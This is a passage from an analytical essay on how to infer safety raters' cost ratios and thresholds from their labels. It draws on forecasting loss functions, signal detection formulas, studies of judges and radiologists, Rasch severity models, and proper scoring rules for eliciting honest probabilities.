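All these methods start from a family of loss functions and select the one that fits best. In *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019) object that no number of forecasts and outcomes can identify a loss function, because many different loss functions make the same quantity optimal to report. The data can at best identify which quantity the forecaster reports, such as the mean or the 40% quantile.

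Multiplying linex loss with φ = 1 by exp(f), for example, makes the loss from any given error grow as the forecast f rises. For any given forecast, guessing too low is still worse than guessing too high, by the same ratio as before. But the added loss from raising the forecast cancels the effect of this asymmetry, so the best forecast is the expected value. A forecaster with this loss would look unbiased. Neither the presence nor the absence of bias is therefore enough to show whether a forecaster's losses are symmetric.

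Even the quantity a forecaster is reporting can be ambiguous. Schmidt and colleagues simulate a forecaster who always reports a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean of a bell curve. This forecaster is reporting both the 40% quantile and the 35% expectile. Expectiles are lopsided versions of the mean, as quantiles are of the median. In the worked example, the forecaster who reported 3.75% might have had Linex loss with φ = 1.5 or might have been reporting a 77% quantile. We could distinguish the two only if the uncertainty changed. At a variance of 2, the Linex forecaster would report 4.5% and the quantile forecaster about 4.1%.

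Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate which quantile forecasters report, without estimating their costs. They studied the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of next-quarter economic growth from 1969 to 2012. Forecasts made near the end of a quarter were consistent with a constant quantile of 59%, which is slightly optimistic. Forecasts made in the middle of a quarter were consistent with a quantile that changed with the outlook. By their estimates, the Federal Reserve reported roughly its 46% quantile when it predicted no growth and its 67% quantile when it predicted 5% growth, although the difference between 46% and the median was too small to distinguish from chance.

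Their other example is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' model, which predicted daily rainfall in London on 2,192 days. Its forecasts also leaned further upward when it predicted heavy rain. A forecast of 1 mm corresponded to about the 42% expectile, and a forecast of 10 mm to about the 70% expectile. The model's developers tune it by hand, and their fear of floods may have shaped the forecasts, but an imperfect simulation of storms could produce the same pattern. Schmidt and colleagues list differences in information and transformations of the data, as well as preferences, as possible sources of a lopsided forecast.

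### Other reasons why forecasters disagree

Rational forecasters will all report the same number if they have the same loss function, know how the economy works and have the same information. Conrad and Lahiri (2024) set out these three conditions in a survey of the field, *Heterogeneous Expectations among Professional Forecasters*. Explanations based on unequal costs assume that the first condition fails, and most rival theories assume that one of the other two does.

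The simplest alternative explanation is that forecasters have different information. A related theory holds that they update at different times, so some forecasts in any survey are out of date. Slow updating explains why successive errors go the same way, since a forecaster who has not revised will repeat the mistake, but it does not explain why errors fail to average out over many years. Capistrán and Timmermann add that high and volatile inflation gets more news coverage, which should prompt people to update more often and make their biases smaller, but biases in the survey were larger at such times. Conrad and Lahiri also object that individual forecasters tend to overreact to news, which models of rational people with stale or noisy information do not imply.

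Forecasters may also disagree because they are still learning how the economy works. Capistrán and Timmermann doubt that this explains much, because learning should reduce disagreement as evidence accumulates, and disagreement rose again after 2000. They concede that a proper test would need to account for experienced forecasters leaving the survey and new ones joining.

Strategic reporting is harder to separate from unequal costs. A forecaster whose fees depend on a reputation for skill may adjust a forecast to impress clients. This could be a rival explanation or a source of the unequal costs, and Capistrán and Timmermann treat it as a source. Either way, the published forecast is not the forecaster's honest expectation.

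Conrad and Lahiri themselves give most weight to prior beliefs, especially about the long run. Forecasters begin with different views of how the economy works, attach different weight to new figures, and revise slowly, so some are persistently optimistic and others persistently pessimistic. In a survey of forecasters at German banks and insurers, predictions of eurozone inflation three years ahead differed most between people and changed least from one year to the next, as we would expect if each forecaster had their own fixed idea of normal inflation.

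Forecasters with stable costs would also produce stable rankings, and their safety margins would also shrink as the date approaches and uncertainty falls. Disagreement about a year's inflation normally narrows as the year goes on, but during the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 it widened in both years and peaked in November. This did not settle which explanation is right, because higher uncertainty would have magnified the effect of cost differences, but the surge also gave people with different theories of inflation more to disagree about.

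Conrad and Lahiri conclude that the link between forecasters' disagreement and the uncertainty they report is fairly weak and depends on the period. This counts against costs as the main source of disagreement, because disagreement should then rise and fall with reported uncertainty. Capistrán and Timmermann's correlation of 0.72 used uncertainty estimated from past inflation and came from the part of their sample after 1979.

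The best way to separate beliefs from costs is to ask about beliefs directly. The Survey of Professional Forecasters partly does this by asking participants for a histogram, in which they assign probabilities to several ranges of inflation, as well as a single number. Capistrán and Timmermann used these histograms to measure each person's uncertainty, and rejected symmetric loss for 16 of 54 forecasters. But they still calculated errors from the actual outcomes, so someone with mistaken beliefs could look like someone with unequal costs. A researcher can instead compare each forecaster's single number with the expectation implied by their own histogram.

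Clements (2014), in *US inflation expectations and heterogeneous loss functions, 1968–2010*, used the histograms to examine forecasters individually and found little evidence of asymmetric loss. This seriously challenges the cost explanation because it comes from the same survey and draws on the forecasters' own stated beliefs. It isn't conclusive, since a forecaster who shades the single number might shade the histogram too, and wide ranges could hide a small safety margin. The result also concerns inflation, so it doesn't settle whether the IMF had reason to be gloomy about Italy's budget. Still, much of what looked like unequal costs in the inflation forecasts may have been mistaken belief, and a researcher who infers raters' costs from their labels alone could confuse the two in the same way.

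## Estimating a rater's cost ratio from labels

Two raters can flag the same output even when their beliefs and cost ratios differ. Suppose one thinks the output has a 60% chance of being harmful and considers a miss as bad as a false alarm (c = 1), so her threshold is 50%. The other sees only a 30% chance of harm but considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm (c = 4), so his threshold is 20%.

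More labels from the same people would not separate the two. The rule that a rater flags when p exceeds 1/(1 + c) is equivalent to

$$c \times \frac{p}{1-p} > 1$$

where p/(1 − p) is the odds of harm. If one rater's odds are twice another's on every item and her cost ratio is half as large, the two will agree on every label they ever give. Labels alone can only tell us about the product of the odds and the cost ratio.

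To separate a rater's cost ratio from their beliefs about risk, a developer needs more than the labels. Gold items show how often the outputs that a rater only just flags are actually harmful. Raters can also state a probability with each label, or the developer can vary the payoffs and see which labels change. The payoff method is hard to interpret because people move their cut-offs too little. Using gold items requires assuming that raters' beliefs are right on average, as economists have assumed about forecasters. Someone who mistakes every 20% risk for a 50% risk, and minds both errors equally, will behave exactly like a well-informed rater with c = 4.

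Bakalar and colleagues illustrate this by reversing their chemotherapy example. Suppose a doctor treats women whose risk of cancer is 25% or more and men whose risk is 16% or more. These thresholds imply a cost ratio of 3 for women and about 5 for men. The doctor may believe that a missed cancer is worse for a man, or may overestimate men's risk.

### From error rates to a cost ratio

Bakalar and colleagues also use the signal detection model to calculate the cost ratio implied by a person's labels. The method needs a set of posts that an expert has also judged. The two error rates give the cut-off and the discrimination:

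$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{false alarm rate}), \qquad d' = t - \Phi^{-1}(\text{miss rate})$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into the point below which that share lies. The next step is to work out how likely harm is for an item exactly at the cut-off. Under the model, harmful items produce that amount of evidence exp(td′ − d′²/2) times as often as harmless ones. Multiplying this by φ/(1 − φ), where φ is now the share of harmful items, gives the odds of harm at the cut-off. A cost-minimising rater is indifferent there, so the cost ratio is one divided by those odds:

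$$c = \frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}\exp\left(-td' + \frac{d'^2}{2}\right)$$

Here are two invented raters who judge the same items, 20% of them harmful.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 30% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |
| Cut-off, t | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Implied cost ratio, c | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Implied threshold | 11% | 33% |

Rater B is more cautious about missing harm than a rater with the same discrimination who minded both errors equally. B misses 30% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, whereas the other rater would miss about 45% and wrongly flag about 5%. B's error rates alone could suggest a preference for missing harm over raising false alarms, but harmless items are four times as common. In a batch of 100, B raises eight false alarms and misses six harmful items, while A raises 24 false alarms and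 misses two.

The estimate depends heavily on φ. Developers often add extra harmful items to a gold set to measure misses. If half of the gold items were harmful, but the raters had set their cut-offs for a queue in which 20% were, using 50% in the formula would reduce A's ratio from 7.9 to 2.0 and B's from 2.0 to 0.5. A's ratio would still be about four times B's, because changing φ scales both by the same factor. Comparisons between raters on the same items are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

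Small gold sets also make the estimate imprecise. If A's miss rate came from two misses among 20 harmful items, one fewer miss would raise the estimate to 13.5 and one more would lower it to 6.0. With no misses, the formula gives no finite estimate. A developer with 20 harmful gold items can conclude that A is probably cautious, but can't tell whether A's ratio is 6 or 13.

If the rater is a model that gives each output a numerical score, a developer can avoid assuming two bell curves. For Facebook's classifiers, Bakalar and colleagues propose estimating what share of the posts with scores close to the cut-off are violations. They fit a weighted line through these posts instead of taking a simple average, because low scores are much more common than high ones and would pull the average down. If 25% of the posts at the cut-off are violations, the implied cost ratio is 3. Human labellers do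 not report such a score, so the method for them has to infer the cut-off from their errors.

The calculation also works for comparisons between a refusal and a full answer if an expert has judged whether the answer was harmful. Choosing the refusal counts as flagging the answer. The estimate would be less reliable than one from safety labels, since a rater may choose the refusal because the answer was badly written.

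### Easy items and strict experts

Bakalar and colleagues warn against comparing raw error rates because easy items affect them so much. Most posts on a social network are plainly harmless, such as birthday greetings. Suppose a developer adds 160 greetings to the batch of 100 items and A correctly passes them all. A's false alarm rate falls from 30% to 10%, although A judges the doubtful items exactly as before.

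The formula is also distorted by the enlarged batch, giving A a cost ratio of 12 instead of 7.9. A large block of obvious greetings and a smaller group of doubtful posts do not form the single bell curve the model assumes, so the extra correct answers inflate the estimate of A's discrimination. A's threshold has not changed, but A appears less cautious by the raw false alarm rate and more cautious by the formula. A gold set made up mostly of doubtful items would reduce the distortion.

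The expert is also most likely to be wrong on doubtful items. Suppose an expert catches every harmful item but marks 20% of the harmless ones as harmful, and the raters' mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. By this expert's labels, 36% of the items are harmful and A seems to miss 37% of them. A's estimated cost ratio falls from 7.9 to 1.6. B's falls from 2.0 to 0.8, so B, who considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, appears to consider it slightly less bad.

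The expert's labels are treated as the truth but reflect the expert's own caution, so the estimates measure how cautious the raters are relative to the expert. In this example, the two raters stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from a factor of four to a factor of two. If the expert and a rater share a misconception, their mistakes will also be related, and the direction of the error in the estimates becomes hard to predict.

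### Disagreements that run one way

A developer with no gold items can still get some evidence about raters' cost ratios from how they disagree. Suppose two raters hold the same beliefs and make no slips, but one has a threshold of 11% and the other 33%. They will disagree only on items with an 11% to 33% chance of harm, and the stricter rater will always be the one who flags them. Random slips would produce disagreements in both directions, including on items that are obviously safe or obviously harmful.

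Courts are a good place to look for this pattern because several judges may vote on the same case. Sigstad's *Monotonicity among Judges* describes two judges on a São Paulo appeal court who decided 59 cases together. One was stricter in 14% of the cases (about eight), the other in 3% (about two), and they voted the same way in the rest. This split suggests a difference in thresholds with a little noise, but with only ten disagreements, two equally strict judges would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

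Larger panels broke the pattern more often. At least one pair of judges reversed their usual order of strictness in about 35% of non-unanimous cases in the São Paulo court, 42% in the US Supreme Court and 49% in Brazil's Superior Court. In *Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026), his summary for general readers, Sigstad suggests that a judge might be tough on drug offences and lenient on white-collar crime. Large differences in strictness were much more reliable than small ones. The strictest and most lenient judges on a panel changed places in only 4.3% of cases in the São Paulo court and 1.1% in the US Supreme Court.

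Even when raters differ only in their costs, the more cautious one will sometimes pass an item that the other flags, because their evidence is imperfect. If raters A and B receive their evidence independently, 27% of the time A will flag an item that B passes, and 7% of the time B will flag one that A passes. About a fifth of their disagreements therefore run against their difference in caution, much as they did for the two judges. If A and B had the same cut-off and discrimination, their disagreements would divide evenly. A few exceptions therefore do not rule out unequal cut-offs, and the useful evidence is how lopsided the disagreements are.

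Lopsided disagreements can have causes other than costs, however. A rater who believes harm is more common, defines "harmful" more broadly, or habitually answers yes will also produce them. So can a bored rater who leaves every difficult item on a default setting of "safe". The kind of item raters disagree on does not identify the cause either. Without gold items, a developer can treat an item as doubtful if a large pool of raters is divided on it. Disagreements concentrated on doubtful items are evidence against random slips, but two raters with the same threshold and imperfect evidence would also disagree mostly on those items.

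A stable ranking of strictness across topics is further evidence of a lasting difference between raters. If one rater flags more medical advice, more insults and more questions about weapons than another, a misunderstanding of one rule is unlikely to explain the difference. Sigstad found that judges in São Paulo who were strict on one of four kinds of crime (drug, property, violent and economic) also tended to be strict on the others. He found the same pattern across types of constitutional case in the US Supreme Court.

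In these same courts, the judges' ranking often reversed on individual cases. Checking whether averages are stable across topics is therefore a much weaker test than looking at disagreements on shared items. An unstable ranking does not rule out costs either, since a rater's cost ratio may differ between topics.

Two raters who flag equally often may still make different decisions. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied Canadian refugee appeals, where a second judge could be used to check the first judge's decision. Judges who approved the same share of claimants still disagreed about the correct decision for 13% of all claimants. His estimates of the judges' consistency correlated strongly with lawyers' opinions of the judges' ability. A developer who matched raters only on how often they flag would miss such differences.

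### When poor skill looks like caution

A rater may flag many items because they are bad at the task. Suppose a third rater, C, has the same cost ratio as A, 7.9, but a d′ of only 1. Because C's evidence is poor and misses are much worse than false alarms, C's best cut-off is much lower than A's. C will flag 63% of the items, compared with 42% for A. Anyone who assumed that the two were equally skilled would wrongly conclude that C was more afraid of misses.

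The miss rates show the problem with that conclusion. If C differed from A only in having a lower cut-off, C would miss fewer harmful items than A. But C is worse on both errors, which a difference in cut-offs alone cannot explain. C misses 12% of harmful items to A's 10%, and wrongly flags 57% of harmless items to A's 30%.

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found this pattern among radiologists diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays in the US Veterans Health Administration. Patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so each radiologist in a given setting should have received a similar mix of sick and healthy patients. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis of pneumonia but a doctor found it within the next ten days.

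Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the share diagnosed with pneumonia from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the share with a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it, though they should have missed less if radiologists had differed only in their willingness to diagnose. Chan and colleagues estimated that differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions.

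The later visits reveal only misses, because nobody learns so directly whether a patient who received a diagnosis was healthy. Random assignment helps fill this gap. If each rater receives the same share of harmful items, a rater must have flagged all the harmful items in that share that they didn't miss. Suppose an auditor checks only the items that rater A passed in a batch of 100 and finds two misses. If 20 of the 100 items were harmful, A must have caught 18, and since A flagged 42, the other 24 were false alarms. This calculation requires an estimate of the overall share of harmful items, which is also why Chan and colleagues needed a fuller statistical model.

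Developers could apply this method to safety labels by assigning items at random and auditing a sample of those that raters pass. Without random assignment, a rater who flags more may just have received worse material. We can't infer from the medical result how much of the variation among safety raters comes from skill, because reading chest X-rays requires training that few people have, whereas much of the difficulty in safety labelling comes from vague rules.

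### Rasch models of severity

Educational researchers face a similar problem when examiners mark different essays and some mark more harshly. Many-facet Rasch models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, estimate the quality of the essays and the severity of the examiners together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to hate speech. For each comment, survey question and rater, the model gives the odds of choosing one response instead of the response just below it:

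$$\ln(\text{odds}) = \text{hatefulness} - \text{difficulty} - \text{severity} - \text{step}$$

Hatefulness is a property of the comment. Difficulty is how hard it is to get raters to agree with the question; for example, people agree more readily that a comment is disrespectful than that it calls for genocide. Severity is a property of the rater, and the last term is the size of the step from one response to the next. A rater with higher severity flags less here. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which applies the same kind of model to summary quality, higher severity means a stricter rater. Severe raters give lower scores in both cases, but a low score is lenient when rating hatefulness and harsh when rating quality.

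The model is attractive to developers because it needs no gold labels and can compare people who rated different items, provided enough of the items overlap. But it does not solve the identification problem. If raters share the same beliefs, the logarithm of the cost ratio raises the odds of flagging by a fixed amount, just as a lower severity does. A general tendency to overestimate harm has the same effect, so the severity estimate combines that tendency with the cost ratio. The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary, so if the whole pool became more cautious, the comments could be estimated as more hateful instead.

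Sachdeva and Boudol used a dataset in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about 50,070 social media comments. They kept the values estimated from people for the comments and questions fixed, then placed nine language models on the same scale. All nine flagged hate speech more readily than the median person. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general measure of capability.

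A single severity for each model did not capture variation across questions and target groups. The models were especially likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" and generally less likely to label a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. Examples of the largest disagreements suggest that the models interpreted these more severe questions more literally than people did. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Of the 126 adjustments for model and target group, 82 were statistically significant. Unequal costs for different groups might explain some of this variation, but so might different interpretations of the comments.

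Changing the order of the questions also affected severity. With the genocide question first and the sentiment question last, four of the models were significantly less likely to choose a more hateful response. The effect was largest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of doing so fell by nearly half. Reversing a questionnaire does not change how bad it is to miss hate speech, so a shift in measured severity need not mean a shift in costs. The developer should repeat the measurement with a different layout before interpreting a model's severity as a preference about errors.

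### Measuring how raters respond to severity

Rasch models assume that every rater judges the same underlying quantity. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, object that this assumption treats real differences in perception as poor fit. They propose two measures that do not place everyone's perceptions on one scale. Both compare a rater's scores, say from 0 to 4, with a reference that labels each item harmful or harmless.

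Like d′, weighted recall area measures discrimination, which is how well a rater separates harmful items from harmless ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item received a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The calculation multiplies the share of harmful items that received each score by the share of harmless items that received a lower one, then sums these products over all scores.

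Monotonic precision area checks whether each step up the scale means something. Let P(s) be the share of items with score s that the reference classes as harmful. A rater earns credit at each score according to

$$Y(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left[P(s) - \max_{0 \le j \le i} P(j)\right]$$

The rater gains credit when the share of harmful items rises with the score and loses credit when that share falls. Mishra and colleagues add up the credit and divide by the maximum possible, which a rater can reach only by using the scale in a balanced way.

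Monotonic precision depends on a rater's caution as well as their ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones. Suppose two raters both score every harmful item higher than every harmless one. The first gives harmful items a 3 or 4 and harmless items 0 to 2. The second gives all harmful items a 4 and harmless items 0 to 3. Both get a perfect 1 for discrimination, but the first gets 1 for monotonic precision and the second only 0.67. The second rater recognises harm equally well but uses a different threshold.

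Mishra and colleagues tested the measures on ratings of AI-generated images collected by Rastogi and colleagues. When trained experts provided the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision, although they scored about as well as other groups on discrimination. When the rest of the crowd provided the reference, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. The ratings were the same both times, so a low score partly reflects how much a group differs from the people who provided the reference, just as the cost ratio does when an expert is too strict.

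The same reservation applies to their second dataset, 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. Groups for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision when the other raters provided the reference. Mishra and colleagues say that their measures cannot explain why groups differ, and that developers should not use the measures to exclude groups with low scores. They recommend interviews and other qualitative work to look for the reasons.

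### Inferring the rules that raters apply

Another approach looks for the content that leads a particular rater to flag an item. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fit a small, readable model to each rater's labels. They had language models compile a list of 483 safety-relevant concepts, such as ammunition, and an automatic system marked which ones appeared in each text, about ten on average. They then searched for a simple rule that would reproduce the rater's labels from these concepts. One version of the rule adds up positive weights for the concepts present, and the other lists combinations of concepts that are enough to make the rater flag a text. Both assume that a text is safe unless something in it counts as evidence of harm.

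For five language models acting as raters on two safety datasets, these rules predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels on new texts. Oesterling and colleagues also created two artificial raters by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one case and drugs as safe in the other. The fitted rules recovered the difference, which is good evidence that the method can detect a rater who applies a different policy, at least when the difference is that large.

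They then applied it to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged 350 conversations with a chatbot. Raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's response, but some flagged conversations in which the user had been offensive and the chatbot had answered safely. Others flagged responses that changed the subject without rejecting what the user had said, or that asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts who provided the gold labels had marked all of these responses as safe.

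These raters would seem cautious under the methods described earlier. A rater who judges the user instead of the chatbot will raise many false alarms, which the formula of Bakalar and colleagues will convert into a high cost ratio. Clearer instructions might remove those false alarms without changing the rater's attitude to errors. Raters who object when the chatbot changes the subject are harder to classify, because the safety policy was unclear about whether deflection was enough.

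The inferred rules do not give a rater's cost ratio. A large weight on any mention of a weapon may mean that the rater thinks such texts are usually harmful, or that missing a harmful one would be terrible. The version with weights also has a baseline that determines how much evidence the rater needs before flagging. Two raters with similar weights but different baselines may well have different thresholds, but the baseline still combines beliefs with costs.

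DICES has most of the data needed for a first study of safety raters' cost ratios, since every rater judged the same conversations and experts supplied gold labels. A researcher could use the inferred rules to find raters who had misunderstood the task, exclude them, and calculate cost ratios for the rest. The researcher would also need to check how the experts treated deflection, because otherwise every rater who considered deflection harmful would seem more averse to misses than they were.

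## Choosing whose costs count and what to ask raters

A developer who finds that a rater is unusually afraid of misses still has to decide whether to correct her labels. Her caution is a bias only if the developer's cost ratio is the right standard, and that depends on why the developer asked for her opinion.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles raters can play. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about something the designers don't know, such as whether a drug dose is correct. Or they can have authority of their own to decide how the system should behave, as a kind of "mini-legislature" for the public.

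In the first role, the rater's job is to predict the designer's decision, so a cost ratio that differs from the designer's is an error. OpenAI's researchers wrote that with InstructGPT, an early assistant, they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Designers lose nothing by overruling a rater in this role who is more cautious than they are.

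A rater who supplies evidence about facts causes a problem even if her ratio matches the designer's. The developer wants to know how likely harm is, and her verdict reveals only which side of her threshold the answer fell on. (Coyne also allows for evidence about what a community believes or prefers. If the developer wants to learn how the public weighs the two errors, the raters' ratios are the data.)

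If raters have authority, their cost ratios are part of the judgment they are asked to give. One of Coyne's sample instructions asks the rater, "as a representative of the community", how to weigh helpfulness against harmfulness. The answer is roughly a cost ratio, and a developer that replaced it with its own would be ignoring the people it had chosen to consult.

Coyne considers the first and third roles incompatible, because a company can't choose raters because they agree with it and also claim that they speak for the public. He warns of companies that shift responsibility onto raters while keeping control of the decisions. A company would be doing this if it advertised a representative panel and then quietly adjusted the panel's labels to its own cost ratio.

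### Whether to correct a cautious rater

One reason to correct the labels is that most raters were not chosen to represent anyone. Coyne thinks that holding the job does not in itself give annotators authority. They would need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by their judgments. A typical pool of contractors meets neither condition. Their caution may also come from an audit that re-examines only the items they passed, rather than from their values. Correcting the labels also makes the company clearly responsible for the result, because it sets the ratio itself.

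Some raters, though, are cautious because they or people like them will suffer the harm. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that LGBTQ+ people and young adults are more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. People who often receive abuse may well judge the harm of a missed toxic comment better than a designer who never receives any. Coyne makes a related argument that outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will harm the people it affects. The argument draws on standpoint epistemology, which holds that a person's social position affects what they can know.

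Correction could also erase knowledge that looks like caution. Suppose that a comment contains a coded insult. One rater, who belongs to the targeted group, recognises it and puts the chance of harm at 60%. The others miss it and put the chance at 20%. She minds both errors equally, so she flags the comment, while the others pass it. A method that assumed everyone shared the 20% estimate would estimate her cost ratio at above 4. Correcting her label to a ratio of 1 would change it to "safe", removing the only label that reflected the insult.

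These are good reasons to consult exposed people about the cost ratio and to be wary of corrections based on labels alone, but weaker reasons to leave the labels uncorrected, because ordinary pooling doesn't protect a minority either. If 10% of raters would flag a comment as harmful and the developer takes the majority vote of five raters drawn at random, the comment is labeled harmful less than 1% of the time.

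### Setting the cost ratio openly

A developer could instead set the cost ratio as policy, publish it, and check whether the labels follow it. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) supports this approach with a philosophical argument that any inference from data risks error, and that deciding how much each kind of error matters is more an ethical and political judgment than a technical one. If the developer doesn't make that judgment, the raters will make it one label at a time. Röttger and colleagues add that people outside the company can review and challenge a written policy.

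Criminal law has a famous published cost ratio in William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* equates this with a conviction threshold of about 90%. If convicting someone corresponds to flagging an output, c is 1/10 and the formula gives 91%. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* proposes that courts estimate the social costs of the two errors, calculate the threshold that minimises them, and tell jurors the number. A developer could do the same for each type of harm, for example with a ratio of 20 for instructions on poisoning someone (a threshold of about 5%) and a ratio of 1 for rude jokes (a threshold of 50%).

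Deciding who should choose these cost ratios is harder, and Coyne's answer depends on the subject. He thinks a company has a strong claim to decide its assistant's tone, because the product and reputation are its own, but should seek binding input from a representative group on politically controversial matters. He treats conflicts between values as another question of this kind, so different bodies might set the ratios for medical advice and political satire. Collective Constitutional AI, an existing method, has an outside group choose the principles a model applies. Such a group could also choose cost ratios after hearing from the people most exposed to each harm, although this would be a new use of the method.

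If the company alone decides, it has a commercial reason to set the ratio too low, at least until the harm from misses brings bad publicity or a lawsuit. Needless refusals annoy its customers, while the harm from a miss may fall on someone who has never used the product.

Once the ratio is public, the developer can use gold items to estimate whether raters are following it. It is harder to find out why a rater didn't. As *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out, raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so a wrong label could come from a misread rule or from a different threshold. Asking for both the guideline and the verdict helps, but a rater may decide on the verdict first and then look for a guideline to support it.

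### Asking for a probability and a severity

If raters reported only how likely harm is, the designer could set the threshold. Five raters who each put the chance of harm at 25% will all pass an item if they mind both errors equally, and it will look perfectly safe. Given their probabilities, a designer who considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a false alarm can flag the same item, and can later change that ratio without paying for new labels.

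Asking raters about severity separately lets the designer treat a 10% chance of a mild insult differently from a 10% chance of a poisoning. Severity ratings still reflect raters' values, but they are easier to examine separately than as part of an overall verdict.

People can supply useful probabilities, at least for simple images. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people to label small, mostly ambiguous pictures of things like frogs and trucks. Each person gave the most likely label and its probability, could add a second label with a probability, and ticked any labels they thought were definitely wrong. Image classifiers trained on these answers from about six people per picture did about as well as classifiers trained on single labels from about 51 people per picture.

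The detailed answers required fewer people but more time in total. They took a median of 32 seconds per picture, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single label, so six people needed about 190 seconds, while 51 people giving single labels had needed about 90. The researchers estimate that asking only for the most likely label and its probability would have cut the total to 77 seconds, and models trained on that information performed only slightly worse. A rater judging harm would likewise need to give just one number. However, Collins and colleagues warn that "50%" may mean different things to different people. The accuracy of someone's probabilities is also harder to check for doubtful medical advice than for pictures of frogs.

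More seriously, people's costs can affect the probabilities they report. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies with 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia. Participants read the numerical chance of some impact, such as flooding, and issued a warning by choosing a cell in a grid. The grid had separate axes for likelihood and severity, so participants could show that an impact was serious without exaggerating its likelihood. Many still chose a higher likelihood for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated chance.

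In the main study, the effect was significant in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. In the smaller pilot, it appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. But in every country, participants gave higher likelihoods to impacts they considered more severe. Most seemed unaware that they did this. When asked to choose between the two strategies, only 17% to 32% in each country endorsed raising the likelihood for severe impacts.

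Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that forecasters were guarding against the more harmful mistake of underestimating a disaster. They also consider another explanation, that a 40% chance seems high for a disaster because disasters are rare. Evidence from the general public is mixed. In one study that *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports, people gave an average probability of 46% for a bad outcome and 37% for a neutral one, but a follow-up found a different pattern. Safety raters might well do what the forecasters did. If a rater who believes the risk is 20% reports 30%, a designer with a threshold of 25% will flag an item that should have passed.

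### Paying for honest probabilities

A developer can make such shading costly by paying raters with a proper scoring rule. This is a formula that sets the payment from the stated probability and the eventual outcome, so that a rater who wants the highest expected payment does best by reporting what they believe. One version of the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, pays

$$1 - (q - y)^2$$

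where q is the stated probability of harm and y is 1 if the item proves harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be what the rater really believes. The expected payment is

$$1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it. The payment is therefore highest when q = p. For a rater who thinks the risk is 20%, the choices look like this:

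| Stated probability | Payment if harmful | Payment if harmless | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The formula doesn't depend on how much the rater fears a miss. But the penalty for shading a report is only the square of the gap between what the rater believes and what they report. Reporting 30% instead of 20% loses 0.01, which is a tenth of a cent if the maximum payment is 10 cents an item. A rater who dreads letting harm through, or expects a reprimand for it, may accept that loss.

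The rule also assumes that people care only about their average payment. A rater who dislikes uncertainty can report 50% and receive 0.75 whatever happens. *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015) describes how to recover beliefs from people who feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so the distortion is at least partly correctable.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train language models as raters in *Judging with Confidence*. Each model read two responses and stated the probability that the second was better. Training on 50,000 comparisons reduced one model's average squared error to 0.076, compared with 0.107 to 0.126 when the researchers only prompted it for a probability. These results provide little evidence about how people would respond to payments based on the score, because the labels came from another language model playing randomly assigned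 personas.

The choice of which outcome to predict also matters. The models learned to predict what share of a population would prefer a response. If that population were unusually afraid of misses, a perfectly trained model would reproduce its caution. Similarly, people paid to match an expert's verdict would be predicting the expert's threshold as well as the facts. To obtain a probability of harm, the developer needs gold items for which someone has established whether the answer was actually harmful, and nobody can establish this for many kinds of harm.

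### Telling raters the threshold

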